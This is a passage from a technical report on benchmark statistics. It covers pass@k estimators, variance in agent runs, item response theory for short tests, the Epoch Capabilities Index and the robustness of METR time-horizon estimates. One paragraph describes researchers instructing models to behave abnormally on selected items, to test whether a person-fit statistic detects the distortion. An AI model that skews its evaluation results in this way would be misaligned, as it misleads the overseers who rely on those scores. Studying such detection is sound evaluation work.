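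Most benchmarks in this report are far smaller. Miller calculates that a test of 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect gaps of at least 13.2 points with one attempt per item and 7.5 points with ten.

### One success in five, five in five, or a majority

Averaging the results of repeated attempts estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Evaluators also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits cases where someone can recognise a correct answer and retry after a failure, as a programmer with good automated tests can.

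Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at an item and the evaluator wants pass@5. The obvious calculation takes 30% as the success rate and works out the chance that five attempts don't all fail: 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this method gives estimates that are too low on average, and introduced an unbiased one. With n attempts at an item and c successes,

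pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. In the example, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

0.917 is the better estimate, even though a model with a true success rate of exactly 30% has a pass@5 of 0.832, because the evaluator doesn't know the true rate. If she repeated the ten attempts many times with such a model, the unbiased estimates would average 0.832, while those from the obvious method would average only 0.760. The unbiased estimate can still be well off for a single item, so evaluators average it over all the items in a test.

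A much larger error comes from applying the formula 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k to the score for a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a pass@1 of 34.4% for DeepSWE-preview, an open model for programming, on SWE-bench Verified. The formula gives a pass@5 of 88%, but the measured figure was 52.9%. Retrying helps little on items that the model almost never solves, and the average score doesn't show how many of those there are, so a reader can't calculate pass@k from a published pass@1 alone.

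The unbiased formula also can't estimate pass@k for a k larger than the number of attempts made. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) avoids this limit by estimating how success rates are distributed across tasks, using a mixture of beta distributions. With five attempts per task, its estimates closely followed a reference based on 80 attempts.

Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is a stricter measure for reliability and is relevant when nobody checks the output. OpenAI's 62.5% for Astra on spreadsheet questions was a score of this kind. DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 was only 15.5%.

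Majority voting takes the most common of several answers and scores only that one. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't require anyone to know which answer is right. But it can lower a score as well as raise it. The following figures are for five attempts at one item, where all wrong answers are assumed to agree, as they must on a yes-or-no question.

| What counts as success | Item solved 30% of the time | Item solved 70% of the time |
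|---|---|---|
| A single attempt (pass@1) | 30% | 70% |
| At least one of five (pass@5) | 83% | 99.8% |
| The majority answer | 16% | 84% |
| All five (pass^5) | 0.2% | 17% |

When wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. Wang points out that voting changes the quantity being estimated, whereas averaging only makes the estimate of pass@1 more precise.

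### How much agents' scores vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts to see how much chance affects AI agents' scores. They tested three open models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

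Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the results repeatable. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, still scored from 19.8% to 25.2% with one scaffold. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests cause small differences between runs that can grow. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. The model then chose slightly different words, searched for the faulty code in different ways, and solved the problem in only one run. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold.

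These measurements provide real numbers for the variance split. DeepSWE-preview's score of 34.4% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.1 points by the usual formula. Its scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and subtracting the variances leaves about 1.5 points for the choice of items. Averaging ten runs reduces the total standard error from 2.1 to about 1.6 points.

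Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The calculation covers only run-to-run noise, so that many runs can show that one agent is better on these 500 items, but not that it would also be better on similar items.

Averages over many tasks also hide much larger swings on individual ones. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of an early programming agent. The runs all scored between 17.3% and 18.7% overall, although results on individual tasks changed considerably. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents do office work in business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 68% of the available points, even though the testers reset the software to the same state before each run.

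### Errors that more runs on the same set-up can't remove

The computer an agent works on can shift its score in a consistent direction. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same but varied the computing resources across six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended limits to no limits. The model scored 6 points higher without limits than under strict enforcement.

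Under strict limits, the system shut down any task that briefly used too much memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. When the limits were raised further, the score rose faster than the errors fell. The extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages, so the more generous settings tested a somewhat different ability.

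The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used the same method to set the resources for version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

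Scaffolds pose a similar problem for anyone who wants to rank the underlying models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, extend the variance split to include them. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With N items and S scaffolds, it is

M/(M + I/N + A/S + R/(N × S))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. I reflects how much the models' relative performance changes from item to item, A reflects how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and R is the remaining randomness. Adding items shrinks the terms divided by N but does not change A/S.

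On nine agent benchmarks, most of them run with only two scaffolds, this reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would raise it by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were far more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99, so a leaderboard can be useful for choosing between these combinations even when it is a poor guide to which model is better.

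The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because there were so few scaffolds to compare. Pooling the benchmarks gives more dependable estimates, and Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, while running the full set costs more than $47,000.

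## Can a model be rated on tests it has not taken?

Hardy and colleagues suggest running only 14 tasks from each benchmark, which leaves most tasks untried. Published results have bigger gaps, because developers skip whole benchmarks. Item response theory can help with both kinds of gap. Psychologists developed it for exams in which candidates may take different versions of the test. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.

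### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A common version, the two-parameter logistic model, gives the probability that a model with ability θ succeeds on an item:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the success rate rises with ability around that point. A model one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if a is 2, but 62% of the time if a is 0.5.

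Suppose an evaluator already knows a and b for three items, and two models each get two of them right.

| Item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | right | right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | wrong | right |

For each model, the evaluator looks for the ability that makes its answers most probable. Some calculus reduces this to one condition:

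sum of a over the items solved = sum of a × P(success) over all the items

For model A, the left side is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The right side equals 1.5 (0.34 + 0.62 + 0.54) when ability is 0.50, so that is A's ability. For model B, the left side is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the right side equals 2.5 when ability is 1.34, so that is B's ability.

Model B comes out ahead because item 3 separates strong models from weak ones more sharply than item 2 does. Item difficulty doesn't affect this ranking, since b doesn't appear on the left side. If the three items had equal discrimination, both models would get the same ability estimate, whichever two they solved. Difficulty matters when models take different items, because half marks on a hard test imply more ability than half marks on an easy one.

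### An item tells most near a model's own level

An evaluator learns little from an item if she could have predicted the result. Fisher information measures how much an item narrows down a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

information = a² × P(success) × (1 − P(success))

An item gives the most information about a model when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, which happens when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. Item 3's information is 1.0 for a model at that level, 0.42 for a model one unit stronger or weaker, and 0.07 for a model two units away. An evaluator would need about 14 items that are two units off to learn as much as from one well-matched item.

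The information from each item adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The three items in the example give a total of about 1.1 for each model, and so a standard error of about 0.95. The gap of 0.84 between A and B therefore has a standard error of about 1.4, so three items are far too few to rank them.

### Choosing which items to run

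Evaluators use these quantities to shorten tests in two ways. One is to use earlier models' results to choose a fixed subset of items, which they then give to every later model. The other is adaptive testing, in which they start with a guess at the model's ability, run the item that gives the most information at that level, update the estimate and repeat. Either way, they can estimate the score on the full test by using the actual results for the items they ran and the predicted probability of success for the rest.

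*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that two projects, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, used item response theory to compress leaderboards to between 1% and 3% of their items. Both calibrated their items on many different language models. A company that keeps updating a single product has past runs of that product to use instead. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested whether short tests also work in that setting, using a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. She and Lin fitted their models to 287 past runs, then tried to recover the full scores of the next 287 runs from partial results.

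The table shows the average error in percentage points. The fixed subset comes from sorting the questions by difficulty, cutting the list into equal groups and taking the middle question from each. The adaptive test assumes a single ability and equal discrimination for all questions.

| Questions run | Random | Fixed, spread by difficulty | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
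| 200 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With 50 questions, this adaptive test did worse than choosing questions at random. A more complex version, which gives each run several abilities and each question its own discriminations, beat random selection at every test size. Its error was 2.0 points with 100 questions and 1.0 with 200. Random selection needs about 330 questions to reach an error of 1.0, so the adaptive version saves about 130 questions compared with random selection, far fewer than the 319 it saves compared with the full set of 519.

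Elaborate ways of selecting questions could also do worse than random sampling. Subsets built by grouping questions with similar past results did worse than random subsets at sizes of 200 questions or more. Reusing old verdicts for questions whose outcome rarely changed still required running 69% of the test and gave an error of 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 points for a random sample of about the same size.

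She and Lin deployed the fixed subsets although the richer adaptive test was more accurate. A fixed subset can run in parallel, and developers can compare the same questions from one version to the next. Without recalibration, the 200-question subset recovered the scores of five other families of agents with an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for random questions.

All these errors are relative to the agent's score on the full set of 519 questions. Even that score has a standard error of about 2 points as an estimate of accuracy on similar questions, if it lies between 50% and 80%. No choice of subset can remove this error, so careful selection improves estimates of accuracy on similar questions less than the table implies.

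### Short safety tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, some of them at AISI, applied the same tools to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and 192 models. "Ability" here means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. They built three tests of 25 items each and checked them on models they had held back. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.047 for the test of how strictly models refuse, compared with 0.062 for random sets of 25 items. For the truthfulness test, it was 0.041 compared with 0.048. The third test, which covers harm that depends on context, barely did better than random sets, at 0.065 compared with 0.067.

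For several individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively selected items were enough to give a useful estimate, reducing the number of items needed by 97% to 99%. With ten items, adaptive selection had an error 18% to 34% lower than random selection on three of the benchmarks. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

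*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) covers six safety benchmarks and reports needing at least 80% fewer items wherever the method could reach its accuracy target, a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark across ten held-out models. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, it needed about six per model, a reduction of 99.9%. The target is much easier to reach when the models' scores are far apart, so reaching it is weak evidence that six items could separate two models with close scores.

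They also found that item response theory spreads out models that raw scores bunch together near the top. On a set of hostile dialogues written by people, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ran from 1.2 to 6.1. Some of that spread reflects real differences, but by the earlier formula, ability estimates are least certain for models that pass nearly every item. Such a model's ability is far above the difficulty of most items, so each item gives little information about it.

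### When past models are a poor guide

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator knows each item's difficulty and discrimination. In practice she estimates them from a small number of past models. Exams for people have thousands of candidates, but even the large safety study had fewer than 200 models. If all the strong models observed pass an item and all the weak ones fail it, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

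An evaluator who then selects the items with the highest discrimination partly selects items whose estimates are too high by chance. To measure this effect, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination on the other. On AdvBench, a test of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards the middle raised this to 68%.

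*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) studied how far such errors spread, using 29,309 items and only 12 models. Under the usual formula, 88% of the items gave almost no information about a model as strong as the best of the 12. Averaging over the uncertainty in the items' difficulties cut that share to 6.5%, because an item that looks far too easy may be harder than estimated. The two methods often chose different items.

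Neither method reliably beat random selection. When the usual formula chose 200 items, the resulting ranking had an agreement of 0.64 with the ranking from all the items, where 1 means an identical order. Averaging over uncertainty gave 0.87, and choosing items at random gave about 0.96. Mandujano Reyes points out that the full ranking came from the same fitted model, which makes it easy to recover from any reasonable subset of items. That explains why random items did well, but not why the chosen ones did worse.

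He also found that only 2 of the 66 possible pairs of models differed in ability with at least 95% probability. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the data, because a raw score on 29,309 independent items has a standard error of at most 0.3 percentage points. The finding probably reflects the imprecision of this method's ability estimates more than the similarity of the models.

A new model can also have different strengths from earlier ones. If past models did better on algebra than on spelling, the fitted difficulties will rank algebra as easier, and predictions for a model with the opposite pattern will be misleading on items it hasn't taken. On the safety benchmarks, a single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities explained 77%.

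A "person-fit" statistic, which examiners use to catch cheating, can detect some mismatches. It compares a test-taker's answers with those expected at its estimated ability. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be unusually cautious on certain items only, the statistic flagged at least 80% of those runs, but also 10% of normal ones. When the instruction applied to every item, the statistic missed about 80% of runs for two of the three wordings they tried, because a uniform change looks like a different level of ability.

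Predictions based on past models can fail when a new kind of model arrives. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes attempts to predict how new models would do on hard items from how they solved easy ones. The most successful method used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and calibrated the results on models from the previous half-year. Its predictions for late 2025 and early 2026 had about a fifth of the error of a simple baseline. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. Although the method doesn't use fitted difficulties, it still assumes that new models resemble old ones.

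### One scale for models that took different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends the idea from missing items to missing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out its method, in which each benchmark takes the place of an item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The score is now a percentage instead of a single success or failure.

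An invented example shows how this links models that share no tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the first, so its capability is 0. It scores 27% on the second, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 1, since σ(0 − 1) = 0.27. Model B has taken only the second benchmark and scored 73%. Its capability is therefore 2, and it should score about 88% on the first benchmark, which it has not taken. B's estimate depends on A, the only model that took both benchmarks. If A is unusually bad at the second, B's estimate will be too high.

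Real data have many such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The published index rescales the numbers so that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130.

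An error in the anchor shifts every model's score. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index with extra internal benchmarks. abstatisticalconsulting noticed in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* that the company at first gave the anchor score of 130 to a later model also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues put the two Sonnets 0.16 apart, which is between three and four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 a year. Anthropic corrected the error with its next release.

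Even with the right anchor, the scale is a convention. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* contrasts the index, which rises in a fairly straight line, with METR's time horizon, which curves sharply upwards. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. The data are much better evidence for the order of the models than for the size of the steps between them.

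Ho and colleagues calculated their error bars by moving one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the overall misfit rose by 5%. The bars show which estimates the data constrain well, but the 5% threshold is arbitrary, so the bars have no stated probability of containing the true value. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for its published index. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, scores 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The interval is 5 points wide, equal to more than four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

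Neither kind of interval accounts for the possibility that one number can't describe a model. Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, they scored lower than predicted, while Google's Gemini models scored higher. On the newest benchmarks, nearly all models score close to zero, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

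### From capability to hours

A capability of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues looked for a link to METR's time horizon, which METR gets by fitting a curve to a model's successes on tasks of different lengths. They found

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. But small errors in capability become large errors in the predicted horizon. An error of 0.1 changes it by 45%, and an error of 0.2 doubles or halves it. The ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 of each other in capability.

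A close fit across several years of models therefore doesn't guarantee the right order among the newest. Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon* reports that in December 2025 Epoch AI used the index to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, with a line that explained 92% of the variation. By March 2026, METR's figures were about 3.7, 5.9 and 4.9 hours respectively, which put the predicted leader last. METR had enlarged its task suite by a third in the meantime (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), so the hours aren't strictly comparable, but the predicted order was still wrong.

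### A forecast from seven scores

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Before METR had rated either model, a forecaster predicted their time horizons in a forum post, using the few scores available.

The forecaster used four scores for Opus 4.6 and three for Codex. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex led by 65% to 63% with the same scaffold. Opus also had scores on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles), GDPval-AA (professional tasks) and a version of SWE-bench Verified. Codex also had scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming test, and Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The forecaster left out the new models' results on OSWorld, a test of computer use, because it was unclear which of two versions of the test some of them came from.

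The forecaster first added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's data and refitted the capability model on ten benchmarks of agentic work or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then regressed the logarithm of METR's time horizon on capability, using eight models from 2025 that METR had already measured. The most capable of these were given up to twice the weight of the least capable, on the assumption that new models would resemble them most. The fitted line was then used to predict the two new models' horizons from their capabilities.

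The estimate for Codex was close to 8.7 hours, the average guess of the forecaster's social-media followers. The estimate for Opus was far above their average guess of 7.9 hours, mainly because of a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark in the fit. The forecaster did not believe the Opus estimate, because developers tend to publish favorable results and the line had slightly overestimated Anthropic's earlier models and underestimated OpenAI's. The forecaster's own guess was about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

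Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including an exceptionally high one on ARC-AGI-2. After the model was refitted, ARC-AGI-2 looked easier and SWE-Bench Pro looked harder. Opus's best result now counted for less and one of Codex's counted for more, so Codex moved slightly ahead, although nobody had run a new test on either model. The fitted value for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 hours. The forecaster expected METR's result to be lower, because its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor had been 18.5% below the fitted value.

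The revised forecast is dated 20 February, the same day METR published its measurements. *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026) recorded these as 14.5 hours for Opus and 6.5 for Codex. Both figures later fell. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty term until 3 March.

| Hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
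|---|---|---|
| Followers' average guess | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| First fit | far above the followers' guess | close to the followers' guess |
| Forecaster's adjusted guess | 8.7 | 8.25 |
| Fit with Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores | slightly below Codex | slightly above Opus |
| METR, 20 February | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| METR, after the correction | about 12 | about 5.8 |

The February measurements are the fairest comparison because they are uncorrected, like the values for the eight models used in the regression. The adjusted forecast was 40% too low for Opus and 27% too high for Codex. It rated the two models nearly equal, although METR's estimate for Opus was more than twice its estimate for Codex. The first fit had correctly put Opus well ahead. The forecaster then discounted flattering scores and added Gemini's results, and both changes moved the forecast away from METR's estimates.

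A regression on eight models could not be expected to predict much more precisely. If its typical error was about 20%, similar to its error for Gemini 3 Pro, a 95% prediction interval around 8.7 hours would run from about 5 to 15 hours, and would be wider for models stronger than any of the eight. METR's first results for both models fall inside that range. Those results were also uncertain, because METR's interval for Opus was very wide and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task suite as nearly saturated. The episode therefore doesn't show that the method is biased, only that seven scores can establish little about two leading models.

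The reasoning settings also differed. OpenAI's scores for Codex came from "xhigh", whereas METR had tested GPT-5.2, one of the models in the regression, at "high".

Later forecasts with more data have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. abstatisticalconsulting fitted a line relating Anthropic's internal index to the logarithm of the time horizon. The line explained more than 99% of the variation and predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's longest task takes a person 30 hours, so its suite couldn't confirm the second prediction.

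### Scores that are missing by choice

A capability model treats a missing score as if its absence carried no information. That is reasonable when a benchmark came out after the AI model did, or when running it cost too much, because the missing score then makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. But if a developer withholds a score because it is low, the capability model predicts it from the good scores that were published, and the estimate comes out too high.

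Suppose a developer runs a new model on ten benchmarks and estimates its capability from each result separately. Each estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.2, because every model is better at some things than others. If the developer publishes only the best four results, the average of those four estimates will be about 0.18 too high. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, this is more than the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Under their formula, the estimated time horizon would be nearly twice as long as the true one.

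If every developer were equally selective about which scores it reported, much of this bias would cancel out, because all the capability estimates would be too high by a similar amount and the regression that converts them to hours would correct for it. But in the February forecast, many of the older models' scores came from independent evaluators such as Epoch AI, while the new models' scores came largely from their developers. A line fitted to independent scores will overestimate horizons when applied to scores reported by developers.

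Selection also makes benchmarks look easier than they are if developers publish results only when their models do well, so a good score implies less capability. The two effects work in opposite directions, so nobody can calculate the net bias without the missing scores or a good guess at them. The forecaster wrongly guessed that Opus 4.6 deserved a large discount.

A long list of results that includes some weak ones leaves less room for selection. The forecaster trusted Google's scores somewhat more because they included a fairly poor result on GDPval-AA. Another safeguard is to compare all the models on the same benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. The older models' values had all moved slightly, so abstatisticalconsulting infers in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that Anthropic recalculated them on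 the same 11. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it meant refitting the line that converts the index to hours.

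## How firm is a time horizon estimated from a few hundred tasks?

Those forecasts were scored against METR's measurements, which are themselves estimates. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It isn't how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks its measurements.

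*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The suite has since grown to 228, but most are now far too easy to give much information about a leading model.

### From 228 tasks to one number

The 66 shortest tasks in the suite are single steps, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that last from about a minute to 30 hours. The last five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 79 families of similar tasks.

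METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. This calculation excludes failed attempts. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. For 29% of the current tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate.

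Kwa and colleagues had each model attempt each task eight times, and METR now describes six attempts as its standard. The difference hardly matters, because success depends mostly on the task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, going from six attempts to eight would cut the standard error of its average success rate by only about 1%.

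Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the one in item response theory, except that it uses human time instead of a difficulty estimated from the models' own results.

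METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make that model's results most probable. It weights each task by 1/√(number of tasks in its family) so that large families don't dominate. Each task in a family of 16 therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the family has a total weight of 4 instead of 16.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

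The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and imply a slope of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, not measured separately. Because that curve has only two parameters, improvement on very hard tasks can flatten it and shorten a model's 80% horizon.

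METR computes the confidence interval with a three-stage bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. METR used this method to get its interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

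That interval covers chance in the choice of families, tasks and attempts. All 10,000 repeats use the same human times, type of curve and decisions about what counts as a success, so the interval doesn't cover errors in any of these.

### Why fewer failures can mean a shorter horizon

METR showed in March 2026 how sensitive the estimate is to the fitted curve. It changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. This improved the model's results but lowered its estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

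The cause is the penalty for confident mistakes. When a model fails a task, the fitting procedure adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the failure probability that the curve predicted. The penalty is 3.9 if the curve predicted 98% success and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, perhaps through carelessness or a fault in the task. The fitting procedure can reduce the penalty for these failures only by lowering the predicted success rate on short tasks, which requires making the curve flatter everywhere.

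Once the short failures are gone, the curve can be steeper. METR's rounded results imply that β rises from about 0.6 to about 0.95, which gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Actual results | Short failures changed to successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The two curves cross at about 5.5 hours. For longer tasks the steeper curve drops faster, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. But the model's 80% horizon almost doubles, to over 2 hours. METR saw a large drop in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. With few long tasks to constrain the curve, failures on tasks of a few minutes can affect the estimate at 12 hours.

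The mistaken penalty term that METR removed on 3 March was proportional to β², so it also made the slope β too shallow. For strong models, most tasks are shorter than the horizon, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. For weak models, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the error had made their 50% horizons too short.

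### Other reasonable ways to analyse the same results

METR also tried about ten other curves, including some that cap predicted success below 100% and some that follow the local average. For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To see which curve predicted best, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the results for the removed family. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the shared slope beat METR's standard method, on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The published estimate of 12 hours comes from the standard method, so it rests on a curve that predicts new tasks slightly worse than the shared-slope curve, whose estimate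 is about 30% lower.

METR keeps most of its tasks private, but the statements and solutions of 34 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. The next check excluded these 34. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

A drop like that could mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR attributes the drop to Opus 4.6 being very good at optimisation, which the RE-Bench tasks require. On four of the five, its success rate was between 86% and 100%, compared with between 0% and 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The private-only estimate can't show which explanation is right, because removing the RE-Bench tasks also removes almost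 a sixth of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more. Under either explanation, a few tasks account for most of a 40% difference.

Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR compared different people's times on the same task, and its own estimates with measured times where it had both. It concluded that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4.

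Errors in recorded task times can inflate a model's time horizon. The longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that are too high by chance, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded in METR's data, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. As a rough check, METR capped every task's length at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

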